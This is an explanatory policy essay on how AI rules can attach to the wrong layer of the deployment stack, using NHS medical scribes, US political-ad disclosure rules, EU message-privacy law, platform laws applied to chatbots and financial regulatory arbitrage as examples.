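# When AI Rules Attach to the Wrong Layer of the Deployment Stack

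## What is the deployment stack, and how does a rule attach to one layer of it?

Several companies usually contribute to an AI product. One firm designs the chips, another rents them out, a third uses them to train a model, and others adapt the model, build a product around it, sell the product or use it. The *deployment stack* is the sequence of layers between raw computing power and the person whom the finished product affects. A *layer* is one stage of that sequence, together with the parties who control it. Every AI law applies to one or more layers, and different laws apply to very different ones. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A bill on deepfakes and a bill on hiring software bind quite different companies, though the press calls all of these bills "AI legislation".

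*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, uses software that writes up doctors' consultations to show how safety work divides between firms. English hospitals already buy such products, called ambient scribes. A microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript. The scribe company then sends the transcript to someone else's general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. The model returns a summary, the doctor checks it, and it goes into the patient's record. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, nearly everyone in the stack could have done something about it, mostly in different ways.

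Descriptions of the deployment stack differ in detail. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists seven kinds of actor, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) splits the model developer's work into stages. Combining the two gives nine layers.

| Layer | Who controls it | What they can change in the doctors' notes software |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Chip designers and makers (Nvidia, TSMC); cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure) | Whether the model can run, and for whom |
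| Data | Web archives and labelling firms (Common Crawl, Scale AI) | Which accents and how much medical language the model learns from |
| Model training | The upstream developer (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta) | The model's general ability to follow a long conversation |
| Post-training | Usually the same developer | How readily the model guesses, refuses or leaves a gap |
| Modification | A downstream modifier, such as the notes company | Medical vocabulary and note style; sometimes, by accident, the safety training |
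| Product | The notes company | Instructions, templates, filters, access to records |
| Distribution | Model hubs (Hugging Face), app stores, other platforms | Which models and apps people can find and install |
| Deployer | The hospital | Which product to buy, for which clinics, with what checks |
| User | The doctor | The wording of requests, and whether a wrong summary reaches the record |

### From chips to a trained model

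Very few firms control the bottom of the stack. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95%. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading chip factories use. Cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once, but neither they nor the hardware firms can edit a summary of a consultation.

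Data suppliers' influence is indirect, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) rates it as significant. For example, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* warns that AI medical scribes may cope unevenly with regional dialects, speech disorders and people who speak English as a second language. Part of that problem starts with which recordings were collected.

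The upstream developer is the company that trains the original general-purpose model. In pre-training, it feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, rewarding some answers and penalising others. For instance, the developer could reward the model for marking a gap in a transcript and penalise it for filling the gap with a guess.

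### From the model to the patient

A downstream modifier changes another company's model by training it further or through the software around it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and the notes company might do it with a few thousand doctor-approved summaries. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint work in which the model's owner supplies the model and the computing power, while the downstream firm brings data and expertise. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, the notes company can do all the work itself without the developer seeing it. Williams and colleagues cite research that put the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the original training cost, and they warn that it can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to.

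Many products don't change the model's parameters. An API wrapper is a product that sends its users' requests to another company's model and adds its own instructions and interface. The model receives these instructions in a system prompt, before the user writes anything. For the notes software, they might be to list allergies first and never to suggest a diagnosis. The product's maker can also add filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act in several steps. A scribe with scaffolding might book the follow-up appointment as well as mention it. Some models also do better with more inference compute, the computing power used for each answer, so the time a model spends on a note is another setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems,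 such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Experiments are needed to find out which of these layers matters most for a given behaviour.

Distributors decide what people can find. A model hub can remove a modified model, and an app store can delist an app. The next layer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, here the hospital. It chooses the product, connects it to patient records and trains staff. The doctor, as user, also has influence, because many scribes accept free-text requests. NHS England notes that a user can unintentionally get a product to generate output beyond its intended purpose.

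"Deployer" can refer to different layers of the stack. In the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, the developer of a system is its "provider" and the organisation that uses it is its "deployer". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find this unhelpful and use "deployer" for the company between the two that adapts a model to a particular use. Curl and Rozenshtein also use it for companies that turn models into products. So a duty on "deployers" of the notes software would bind the hospital under the Act's definition and the notes company under the other two.

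When lawmakers write a rule for one layer of the stack, they are regulating a role, and one company may hold several roles at once. Google rents out cloud computing, holds a vast store of video through YouTube, trains models and sells applications. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations in over 13,000 public documents and concluded that a network describes the industry better than a chain. User data flows back to improve models upstream, and a firm can be another's supplier in one deal and its customer in the next. The data leave out private deals and are densest around the large model developers, so the real network is probably more tangled.

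### The parts of a rule

The *trigger* of a rule is the fact that makes it apply to someone, such as holding a broadcast licence or training a model with more than a set amount of compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists several elements that triggers in AI law can use, including technical inputs, measures of capability and the context of deployment. The *duty-holder* is the party that must comply, and the *duty* is what that party must do, such as register, test, warn, keep records or pay for damage. These parts can attach to different layers, and lawmakers can move one without changing the others.

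English rules on medical scribes show such a move. According to SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, NHS England told the health service in June 2025 that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least class 1 medical device status. The trigger was the act of summarising, the duty-holder was the supplier, and the duty was to meet the requirements for a medical device. The trigger changed on 29 July 2026. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter written jointly with the medicines and devices regulator, explains that some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician's review now fall outside the device rules. Products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are still covered. The change did not alter the software or underlying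 model of a scribe that only summarises, so the risk of it omitting an allergy stayed the same.

Hospitals still have to assess clinical safety and data protection before they adopt a scribe, and doctors still have to review what it produces. So one product can fall under several rules whose triggers and duty-holders are at different layers.

### Layer mismatch

A *layer mismatch* exists when a rule's trigger or duty-holder is at a layer that does not determine the harm the rule is meant to prevent. It takes three forms, and the doctors' notes software can illustrate all three.

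Sometimes a rule covers an old way of getting a tool while people use a new one. NHS England's guidance on scribes addresses hospitals and clinics that adopt a product, and it expressly leaves out individuals who use unauthorised apps outside their workplace's supervision. A doctor who pastes a transcript into a chatbot on a personal phone may get much the same summary as an adopted product would produce, perhaps from the same model. The doctor still owes the patient confidentiality, but the safety assessment, staff training and monitoring all begin when a hospital decides to adopt a product, so the doctor's use of the chatbot doesn't trigger them.

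In other cases the rule relies on a measurable proxy for risk, and the proxy stops tracking it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the law routinely uses proxies, but they object to compute thresholds. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the month in which OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, models that improve when they use more computing power on each answer. O1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. In the hospital example, a rule that required clinical testing only for scribes on models above a compute threshold would miss a scribe whose small model reasons for longer.

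The trigger that England adopted in July 2026, the supplier's stated purpose, is also a proxy for what the product does. It is easy to check and usually a fair guide. But a free-text request can lead a summarising tool to suggest a diagnosis, and NHS England cautions that products using large language models may acquire new functions unintentionally. It requires suppliers on its registry of scribes to add safeguards against this, and it tells hospitals to review any change in function that could alter a product's legal status. These warnings establish a hazard, but they are not evidence that patients have been harmed this way.

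The remaining form is a duty on a party that cannot change the behaviour. Suppose the upstream developer updates its model and the summaries begin to omit medication doses. If the law holds only the notes company responsible, the company can rewrite its system prompt, add a check or look for another supplier, but it cannot retrain the model if its product is an API wrapper. It may not even learn the cause. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the regulated party: firms keep it to themselves for commercial reasons, firms never notice the risk they have created, or the risk appears only when several firms' components are combined. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes from this kind of split that recording a downstream firm as a system's owner should not by itself make the firm legally responsible for layers beyond its control. In *Unpacking the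 AI Stack*, BSA also wants duties to fit each company's role. BSA is a software trade group, and some of the duties it wants to narrow would fall on companies that build other firms' models into their software.

But control comes in degrees. NHS England holds users responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. A doctor who spots the missing allergy protects that patient but cannot lower the software's error rate. A duty to review therefore helps with a single wrong record but does little about a fault that recurs in thousands of them. A duty can also create control that did not exist before. A hospital that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to bargain with its supplier, and NHS England advises buyers to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, including when the underlying AI model is updated. How far up the stack such bargaining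 reaches depends on the parties. A large hospital group may get its terms from a notes company, which may have much less success with the developer of the model.

### Why distance is not an error in itself

Many sensible rules bind someone far from the harm. Under the EU's regulation on explosives precursors, a seller of chemicals such as ammonium nitrate must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and must report suspicious transactions. The seller doesn't build the bomb or know who will. But the bomb-maker needs the chemical and has every reason to hide, while the seller has premises, records and a business to lose. A milder example from US food law requires the makers of certain additives to print directions for safe use, so that the food producers who buy them stay within the limits. Williams and colleagues offer these rules as models for designing others, but do not measure how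 much harm they prevent.

The chemical seller can stop an attack by refusing a sale, whereas the notes company with its API wrapper has no similar power to prevent the harm. A layer "determines" a harm in this sense when someone there can change whether it happens, however many steps away they are. Curl and Rozenshtein make the same case for chips and cloud computing when the wrongdoers are foreign adversaries or anonymous, since a government can control a concentrated supply even when it cannot find the users.

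A rule attached to a layer far from the use it targets also restricts other uses. Limits on advanced chips hold back medical research as much as weapons work. Fast Company Middle East reports that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. Anthropic could cut off access but could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

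For that reason, a distant rule suits harms that look the same in every setting, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, better than harms that depend on context. The harm from an allergy missing from a consultation summary depends heavily on context, and a chip supplier has no way to tell a good summary from a bad one. A hospital can tell if it checks. It cannot alter the model either, but it can decline to buy the product, and NHS England's registry of suppliers gives it evidence for that decision. However, the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only does preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, so hospitals must still do much of the work of finding out whether a scribe drops allergies.

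## What happened when broadcasting and telephone rules met the internet?

US lawmakers regulated election ads as broadcasts, and European lawmakers regulated private conversations as telephone calls. The companies that ran the transmitters or the wires were few, easy to identify and closely tied to what people saw and heard. Once ads and conversations moved to the internet, the same message could fall outside the rules. Congress kept its definition, while the EU rewrote its own, which disrupted the search for child abuse images. Applying newer online platform laws to AI chatbots has since raised similar problems.

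### US election ads

Ads that attacked a candidate shortly before an election used to stay outside campaign finance law by avoiding phrases such as "vote against". The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 addressed these ads by creating a category called the *electioneering communication*. An ad falls into this category if it is distributed by broadcast, cable or satellite, refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office, and runs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. In congressional races, the ad must also be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district concerned. A sponsor who spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report the spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

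Most of this trigger concerns whom the ad names and when it runs. Only the first condition concerns distribution, and it mattered little in 2002 because sponsors spent mainly on television. But it meant that a sponsor could avoid reporting an attack ad as an electioneering communication by moving it from television to a website.

The 2016 election exposed the gap. Facebook disclosed in 2017 that accounts linked to Russia had bought about 3,000 ads for roughly $100,000. None counted as an electioneering communication, because the 2002 definition covered only television and radio. But Facebook also said that most of the ads did not mention the election or a candidate, so most would have fallen outside the definition even if it had covered the internet. That October, a group of senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, which would have added paid online ads to the definition and required large platforms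 to keep public records of them. Congress did not pass it. The FEC later updated its rules on when a paid online ad must name its sponsor, but it could not change the 2002 definition.

### The FCC's proposal on AI content

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, tried to address AI in political ads. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced the plan in May (FCC, *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort*, 2024). The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to seek public comment on it (Communications Daily, *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote*, 2024). They voted on 10 July and released the text on 25 July.

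Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a station selling airtime to a campaign or interest group would tell the buyer about the disclosure rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, the station would announce this just before or during the ad and put a notice in its political file, the public record of its political ad sales. A television station could make the announcement in text instead of speech, in letters at least 4% of the picture's height, for at least four seconds. The proposal did not ban AI content, and it covered ads about political issues as well as ads for candidates.

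The same duties would have applied to satellite radio, and to cable and satellite television where the operator controls the programming, but not to streaming services, websites or social media. The FCC's powers come largely from its authority over those who use the airwaves, and it was unsure whether they covered even cable. In the Federal Register text, the agency concedes that the main power it relied on did not extend to cable operators, and it invites suggestions for another legal basis. So the FCC chose the distribution layer because it could regulate that layer, without first comparing the layers to see where a disclosure rule would do most good.

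Stations were also poorly placed to know whether an ad used AI, since the people who made the ad decided that. Under the proposal, a station could rely on the buyer's word. The FCC asked what a station should do if a "credible third party" contradicted the buyer, but did not settle the matter. A station could not refuse a suspicious ad from a candidate, because federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' ads. Stations did control whether viewers saw a label, which mattered to the rule's purpose.

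### The argument over legacy media

Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against the proposal, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that Congress had given authority over campaign disclosures to the FEC alone. He also objected to the definition of AI-generated content, which covered images, audio and video made with "computational technology". He argued that almost any modern ad might qualify, so lawyers would advise clients to label everything to be safe. If every ad carried a label, viewers could not use it to tell which parts were fake.

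Carr's argument about "legacy media" matters most for layer mismatch. An ad would carry a government-mandated label on broadcast television, while the identical ad on a streaming service or social media site would carry none. Viewers don't consider which regulator covers which screen, so some might take the missing label as a sign that the online version was real. Broadcasters would also have to meet a requirement that their online competitors did not. If Carr was right about viewers, a partial rule could be worse than no rule, because it would make unlabelled fakes more believable. But Carr put this as a question and gave no evidence of how viewers react.

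The law firm Pillsbury also saw a practical problem for stations. Most state disclosure laws covered only deceptive uses of AI, but the FCC's rule would cover any use, so an ad might need two different labels. These would leave less room for the message and could confuse the public further.

Defenders of the proposal accepted that it was incomplete. Tech Policy Press' *FCC Proposes AI Disclosure Rules for Political Ads* quotes two academics. Sander van der Linden of the University of Cambridge called it a step forward but thought voters might need more protection. Matt Motta of Boston University said it left out the online channels that matter most for reaching younger voters, but still expected it to have important effects if the FCC finished in time. Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024) reports that a defender at a debate with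 Carr replied that the rule would complement the FEC's work and that critics should offer their own solution.

The FCC replied that a federal rule would give every station the same duty. Eleven states had already passed laws on deepfakes in campaign material, and some of those laws expressly exempted broadcasters. The reply doesn't address Carr's concern, which was uniformity for viewers, but the exemptions show that the states had left a gap in broadcasting too.

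### What happened to the proposal, and to the ads

The FCC did not finish before the 2024 election, and Carr later became its chair. The FEC declined in 2024 to write new rules on AI in campaign ads and said that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applied to AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported that the use of AI in politics was still unregulated at the federal level as of October 2026.

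In December 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that Carr's FCC would consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. That standard would attach to a different layer than the FCC's 2024 proposal did, because it would cover the model rather than the broadcast of an ad.

Meanwhile, AI-generated political ads multiplied. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on them in the 2024 campaign. Its first count for the 2026 midterms was 33 ads and $19.7 million by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total at 220 ads and more than $137 million by 11 October. After the election, *Political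 campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

Some of these ads used AI only for stock footage, such as a handshake. Others were closer to what the FCC had feared. Rogelberg describes an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which a fake version of the Democrat James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

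Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that 27% of the ads carried an AI disclaimer, although 30 states required one in some circumstances. An unlabelled ad did not necessarily break the law, because many state laws apply only to deceptive content. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. The labelled share had been 48% in May, but some of the fall may come from the counting method, because the researchers found many of the early ads by searching for disclaimers and their own staff had only just begun looking for unlabelled ones.

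### How much of the money went online?

No published count divides the $187 million between television and the internet. The Wesleyan researchers looked for AI ads on broadcast television, connected TV (streaming services watched on a television set) and digital platforms, but reported one total. The closest figures are in Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026), which breaks down spending on all ads, with or without AI, in House, Senate and governor's races from January 2025 to mid-June 2026.

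| Channel | Spending | Share | Would the FCC's proposal have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | $967 million | 43.3% | Yes |
| Connected TV | $613 million | 27.4% | No, for streamed ads |
| Digital (Meta, Google, Snapchat and X) | $325 million | 14.5% | No |
| Local cable | $272 million | 12.2% | Yes, where the operator controls the programming |
| Other, including radio, satellite and national networks | $57 million | 2.6% | In part |

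By these figures, about 42% of the money went to channels the proposal didn't cover. If AI ads followed the same pattern, roughly $78 million of the $187 million ran online. The true figure could be much higher or lower. AI makes it cheap to produce many versions of an ad, which suits social media, but a research group that specialises in television may find television ads more easily. The share also varies by type of campaign, with Senate candidates putting 59% of their own spending into connected TV and digital platforms and candidates for governor putting in 38%. None of these figures includes videos that campaigns post for free.

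This partly supports both sides of the 2024 argument. Carr was right that the gap was large, and for Senate candidates it covered most of their spending. But the proposal would have applied to channels that took more than half of the money overall. The Wesleyan Media Project's September count, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), found that ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of AI-ad spending. A rule for television and radio could have cut that share substantially if buyers had answered the stations' question honestly. The patchwork that Carr warned of arrived through state laws even without an FCC rule, and voters in 2026 saw labels on some AI ads but not on others.

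Because the proposal never took effect, it cannot have driven any ads online. Whether rules do cause such moves is a separate question.

### Europe's telephone privacy rules

The EU had the same kind of problem with private messages. Its ePrivacy Directive of 2002 bars anyone but the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting a message without the users' consent, unless the law specifically allows it. The directive took its definition of the services it covered from EU telecoms law, which defined an *electronic communications service* as one, normally paid for, that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals" over a network.

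That fitted a telephone company, which carried the call and could also listen to it. With webmail, a broadband company carries the signals, but a different company, the email provider, stores the messages and can read them.

The EU Court of Justice applied the old definition to internet services twice in June 2019. The first case concerned SkypeOut, a paid feature for calling ordinary telephone numbers from a computer or phone app. Belgium's telecoms regulator had fined Skype for failing to register as a telecoms provider. Skype argued that it only supplied software and that other companies carried the calls. The Court ruled that SkypeOut was an electronic communications service because Skype charged users for the calls, had contracts with the telephone companies that connected them, and was responsible to users for the service.

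Eight days later the Court reached the opposite result for Gmail. Germany's regulator had told Google to register, and Google had refused. The Court accepted that Google takes part in sending messages, since it breaks them into packets and passes them to the open internet. But it held that Gmail did not consist wholly or mainly in conveying signals, because internet access providers and network operators did most of that work.

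Both judgments are defensible readings of the text, and together they show how poorly the trigger for regulation had come to match the harm. Someone worried about a company reading private messages has more reason to worry about Gmail than about SkypeOut's arrangements with telephone companies. The EU's general data protection law still applied to Gmail, but that law gives companies several grounds for using personal data without consent, and the ePrivacy Directive is much stricter about the content of messages.

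### A new definition with an old duty attached

By the time of the judgments, EU lawmakers had already agreed on a different definition. The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in December 2018, added *interpersonal communications services*, which let a limited number of people exchange information directly and choose who receives it. It no longer matters who carries the signals. The new definition covers webmail and messaging apps such as WhatsApp, but not messaging that is only a minor extra to another service, such as a chat box in an online game.

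The lawmakers began to classify services by what they did for people instead of by what equipment the company ran, which is close to what critics of layer mismatch usually ask for. However, because the ePrivacy Directive took its definition from telecoms law, the change automatically extended the directive's confidentiality rules to messaging apps from 21 December 2020.

Several messaging and email companies were voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material, usually by comparing a digital fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known abuse images. The companies could argue that this was lawful under general data protection law. The ePrivacy Directive had no equivalent ground for it because it was written with telephone companies in mind, and they did not search calls for illegal content.

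The European Commission proposed a temporary exemption in September 2020, but the Parliament and the member states did not agree on it in time. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU when the new definition took effect, while Google and Microsoft said they would continue. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of suspected online child sexual abuse, found that reports relating to the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. These reports measure detection, so the amount of abuse may not have changed, and not every report leads to an investigation. The change in the law is still the most likely main cause of the fall, given the timing and Facebook's decision to stop scanning.

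The exemption took effect in August 2021. It allows messaging and webmail providers, subject to safeguards, to scan for child sexual abuse material and attempts to groom children, but not to scan audio calls. Child protection groups regard this as the least that the law should permit. Privacy groups and the EU's own data protection supervisor object that scanning everyone's messages is a serious intrusion even when a company does it voluntarily, because the users have not agreed to it. They would see the strict rule of December 2020 as the directive working properly.

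Lawmakers meant the exemption to last three years, until they could agree on a permanent law. The Commission proposed one in 2022, but it stalled over whether authorities should be able to order companies to scan. Lawmakers extended the exemption to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it again to April 2028. Whenever the exemption lapses, the directive's ban applies to this scanning again.

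In December 2023, Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message encrypted this way, so the company that runs the service cannot check images as they pass through its servers. On such services, the exemption permits checks at a layer where the company can no longer read the content.

### Chatbots and the laws for online platforms

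The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 were meant to address harmful content online. Both are built around companies that store, share or index what other people have made. A stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT mostly does none of these things, because the model generates the answer itself and shows it only to the person who typed the request.

The Online Safety Act covers three main kinds of service. A *user-to-user service* lets users encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A *search service* lets people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornography. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, explained in an open letter in November 2024 how these definitions apply to generative AI. A site where users can build chatbots and make them available to others, such as Character.AI, is a user-to-user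 service. The rules on search apply to a chatbot that searches several websites to produce its answer. Ofcom later confirmed that a chatbot is outside the Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography.

The same answer from the same model can therefore have a different legal status depending on where it appears and whether the model searched the web for it. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager instructions for self-harm from what it learned in training. In a private chat without web search, the Act does not apply. If the teenager posts the answer on a social network, the network has duties about it. If the chatbot had found the same instructions by searching several websites, the rules on search would apply to its provider, although the danger to the teenager would be much the same as in the private chat without search.

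The UK government accepted that this was a gap. In February 2026 it announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to bring all AI chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. This extends the existing law to one more kind of product. It doesn't by itself deal with content that is legal for adults but harmful to children, which the Act covers under separate duties.

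The Digital Services Act has similar categories but defines them differently. A *hosting service* stores information that its users provide, and an *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public. Chatbot answers fit these definitions poorly, because the model rather than a user produces them and the public doesn't see them. Parts of a chatbot product may still qualify, such as a store where users publish their own versions of the bot. An *online search engine* lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The words "in any format" could cover a chatbot that searches the web and writes up what it finds, a possibility mentioned in the preamble to the EU's AI Act.

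The strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates such a service, the service must assess and reduce the risks it creates for society and pay for independent audits. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it.

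Designating only ChatGPT's search function would draw an odd boundary. ChatGPT may answer one question by searching the web and the next from its training, and the user may not notice the difference. A risk assessment limited to search answers would leave out much of what people use chatbots for, including long personal conversations. The Commission could instead treat the whole product as a search engine. That approach faces a stronger objection, which is that the company would have duties designed for an index of websites when the main risks come from how its model behaves in conversation.

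The British plan has the same difficulty. Many platform duties, such as those to take down intimate images, assume that harmful content is stored somewhere and that the company can remove it after a complaint. A chatbot's provider has no post to remove, but it can change future answers by editing the system prompt, adding filters or retraining the model. Duties to assess and reduce risk carry over to chatbots fairly well, but duties to remove content mostly do not.

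Some European proposals therefore name the new product directly. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The AI Act already requires providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. This modest duty applies even to a private chat with no web search, which most duties in platform law do not cover.

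## Do rules push risk elsewhere, or does it move anyway?

Activity can leave a regulated channel for two reasons. A rule may make the channel more expensive than an alternative, so firms and customers switch. Or a new technology may make the alternative better, so they would have switched even without the rule. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the rule applies to one layer while much of the activity has moved to another. Finance is a good place to tell them apart, because lenders file detailed records and rules change on known dates.

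### Push and pull

Suppose the old channel costs a firm *c* per transaction, complying with the rule adds *r*, and an unregulated alternative costs *a*. The firm leaves when *c + r > a*, which can happen because a rule raises *r* or because technology lowers *a*. If the old channel costs 100, compliance adds 10 and the alternative costs 105, the firm leaves because of the rule and has a reason to return if lawmakers repeal it. If the alternative costs 90, the firm would leave even without the rule, so repeal would not bring it back.

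The remedy depends on why the activity moved. If a rule drove it elsewhere, regulators can make compliance easier. They can also extend the rule to the alternative, but firms that moved to avoid it may then move again. If people moved because a new technology attracted them, easier compliance achieves little. Extending the rule is more likely to work, because they have a reason to keep using the technology even after the rule covers it. For example, faster hospital approval would help if doctors paste transcripts into a chatbot because getting a scribe approved takes a year. If they do it because the chatbot is already on their phones and works well, a rule or safeguard needs to cover the chatbot.

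Often both causes contribute. If the alternative's cost falls from 115 to 105 while compliance adds 10, neither the rule nor the technology alone would have made the firm switch. Anyone who splits the shift into percentages has to decide how to count this joint effect.

US caps on bank interest pushed savings out of banks, and repealing the caps only partly reversed the move. The federal caps had been in place for decades when market rates rose far above them in the late 1970s. Savers moved to money market funds, which buy short-term debt and did not fall under the caps. The funds grew from less than $4 billion in 1977 to about $220 billion in 1982, by their trade body's count. In December 1982 banks began to offer a competing account with no cap, and the funds lost nearly a fifth of their assets the next year. But savers had got used to the funds, which were growing again by 1984.

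### Goodhart's boundary problem

The standard account of how rules push risk elsewhere comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that effective regulation penalises firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside, and so drives business to the firms outside. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report he wrote with four other economists, sets out how this happens step by step.

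A rule that constrains firms can push risk elsewhere. For example, requiring banks to fund more of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, lowers their returns compared with those of unregulated competitors, and business drifts towards the competitors. The banks then protect themselves by opening connected businesses outside the rule's reach. Before 2007, many banks sponsored structured investment vehicles, separate companies that borrowed for short periods to buy long-term assets.

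In a crisis the flow reverses. Creditors move their money from the unprotected firms to the protected banks. The unprotected firms then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the panic worse. The boundary therefore encourages growth outside the regulated sector in good times and also deepens the collapse.

The report discusses some obvious fixes. Regulating all financial firms alike, or none, would largely remove the boundary, but the report considers neither feasible. Regulators could forbid banks to lend to unregulated firms, but a foreign bank could lend instead, or hedge funds could jointly set up an institution to lend to them. The report accepts that its own proposal, to raise capital requirements during booms, would have the same problem.

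They also remark that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not trying to get around it. So a rule has not necessarily failed if some business has left. In *Border problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) add a second boundary, between countries with different laws, which business can cross in the same way.

All this explains why business would move. It doesn't give the amount, or how much would have moved anyway.

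### US mortgages

Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated both effects in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They use "shadow bank" for a lender that takes no deposits and so escapes most bank regulation. These lenders' share of new US home loans rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015.

The economists used federal records of individual mortgage applications, along with data on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Online lending was spreading everywhere, but tighter regulation hit some banks much harder than others, and those banks were concentrated in particular places. That let the economists compare counties. They studied four burdens:

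- higher capital requirements
- stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a company to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
- lawsuits over mortgages
- the closure of one federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which put its lenders under another

For all four, banks cut back in the counties where the burden grew most, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

To isolate the effect of technology, the economists compared non-banks that took applications online with non-banks that worked in the traditional way. Neither group is subject to bank rules, so those rules cannot explain a difference between the groups. The online lenders grew especially fast even though they charged about 0.15 percentage points more interest, so borrowers seem to have been paying for convenience.

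The economists then built a model in which banks, online lenders and other non-banks compete for borrowers, and used it to estimate how much non-banks would have grown if regulation or technology had not changed. Regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%, or about 12 and 6 percentage points of a 20-point rise.

The county comparisons are good evidence that regulation pushed lending out of banks. The percentages are less certain because they depend on inferring the weight of regulation from how far banks retreated, and banks had other reasons for caution after the 2008 crisis. An earlier draft, summarised in Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, also put regulation first, attributing up to 55% to regulation and 35% to technology.

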